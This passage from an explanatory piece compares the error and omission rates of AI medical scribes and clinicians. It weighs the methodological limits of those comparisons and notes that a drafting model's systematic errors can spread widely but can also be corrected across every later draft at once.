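The researchers also checked whether physicians working alone had left out the same six items as the AI, and found that they had in 21 of 36 notes. But this comparison started from the AI's omissions and didn't count facts that the AI included and the physicians left out, or the reverse, so it doesn't show whether the AI or the physicians left out more overall.

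Fox and colleagues found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per clinician-written note in one public collection and 7.1 in another. In their separate audit of AI scribes, 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The researchers held the clinicians' notes to a stricter standard, so these figures don't show that the scribes were more accurate. Under that standard, leaving out a fact that appeared in the transcript could count as a discrepancy, even if a good short note would omit it.

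Even at equal error rates, human and AI errors could do different amounts of harm. An investigator who misunderstands a rule affects their own cases, while a drafting model that routinely writes "structured" for any series of small deposits could affect every bank that uses it. But a bank that discovers the model's error can correct it for all later drafts at once, which is much harder with a hundred investigators.
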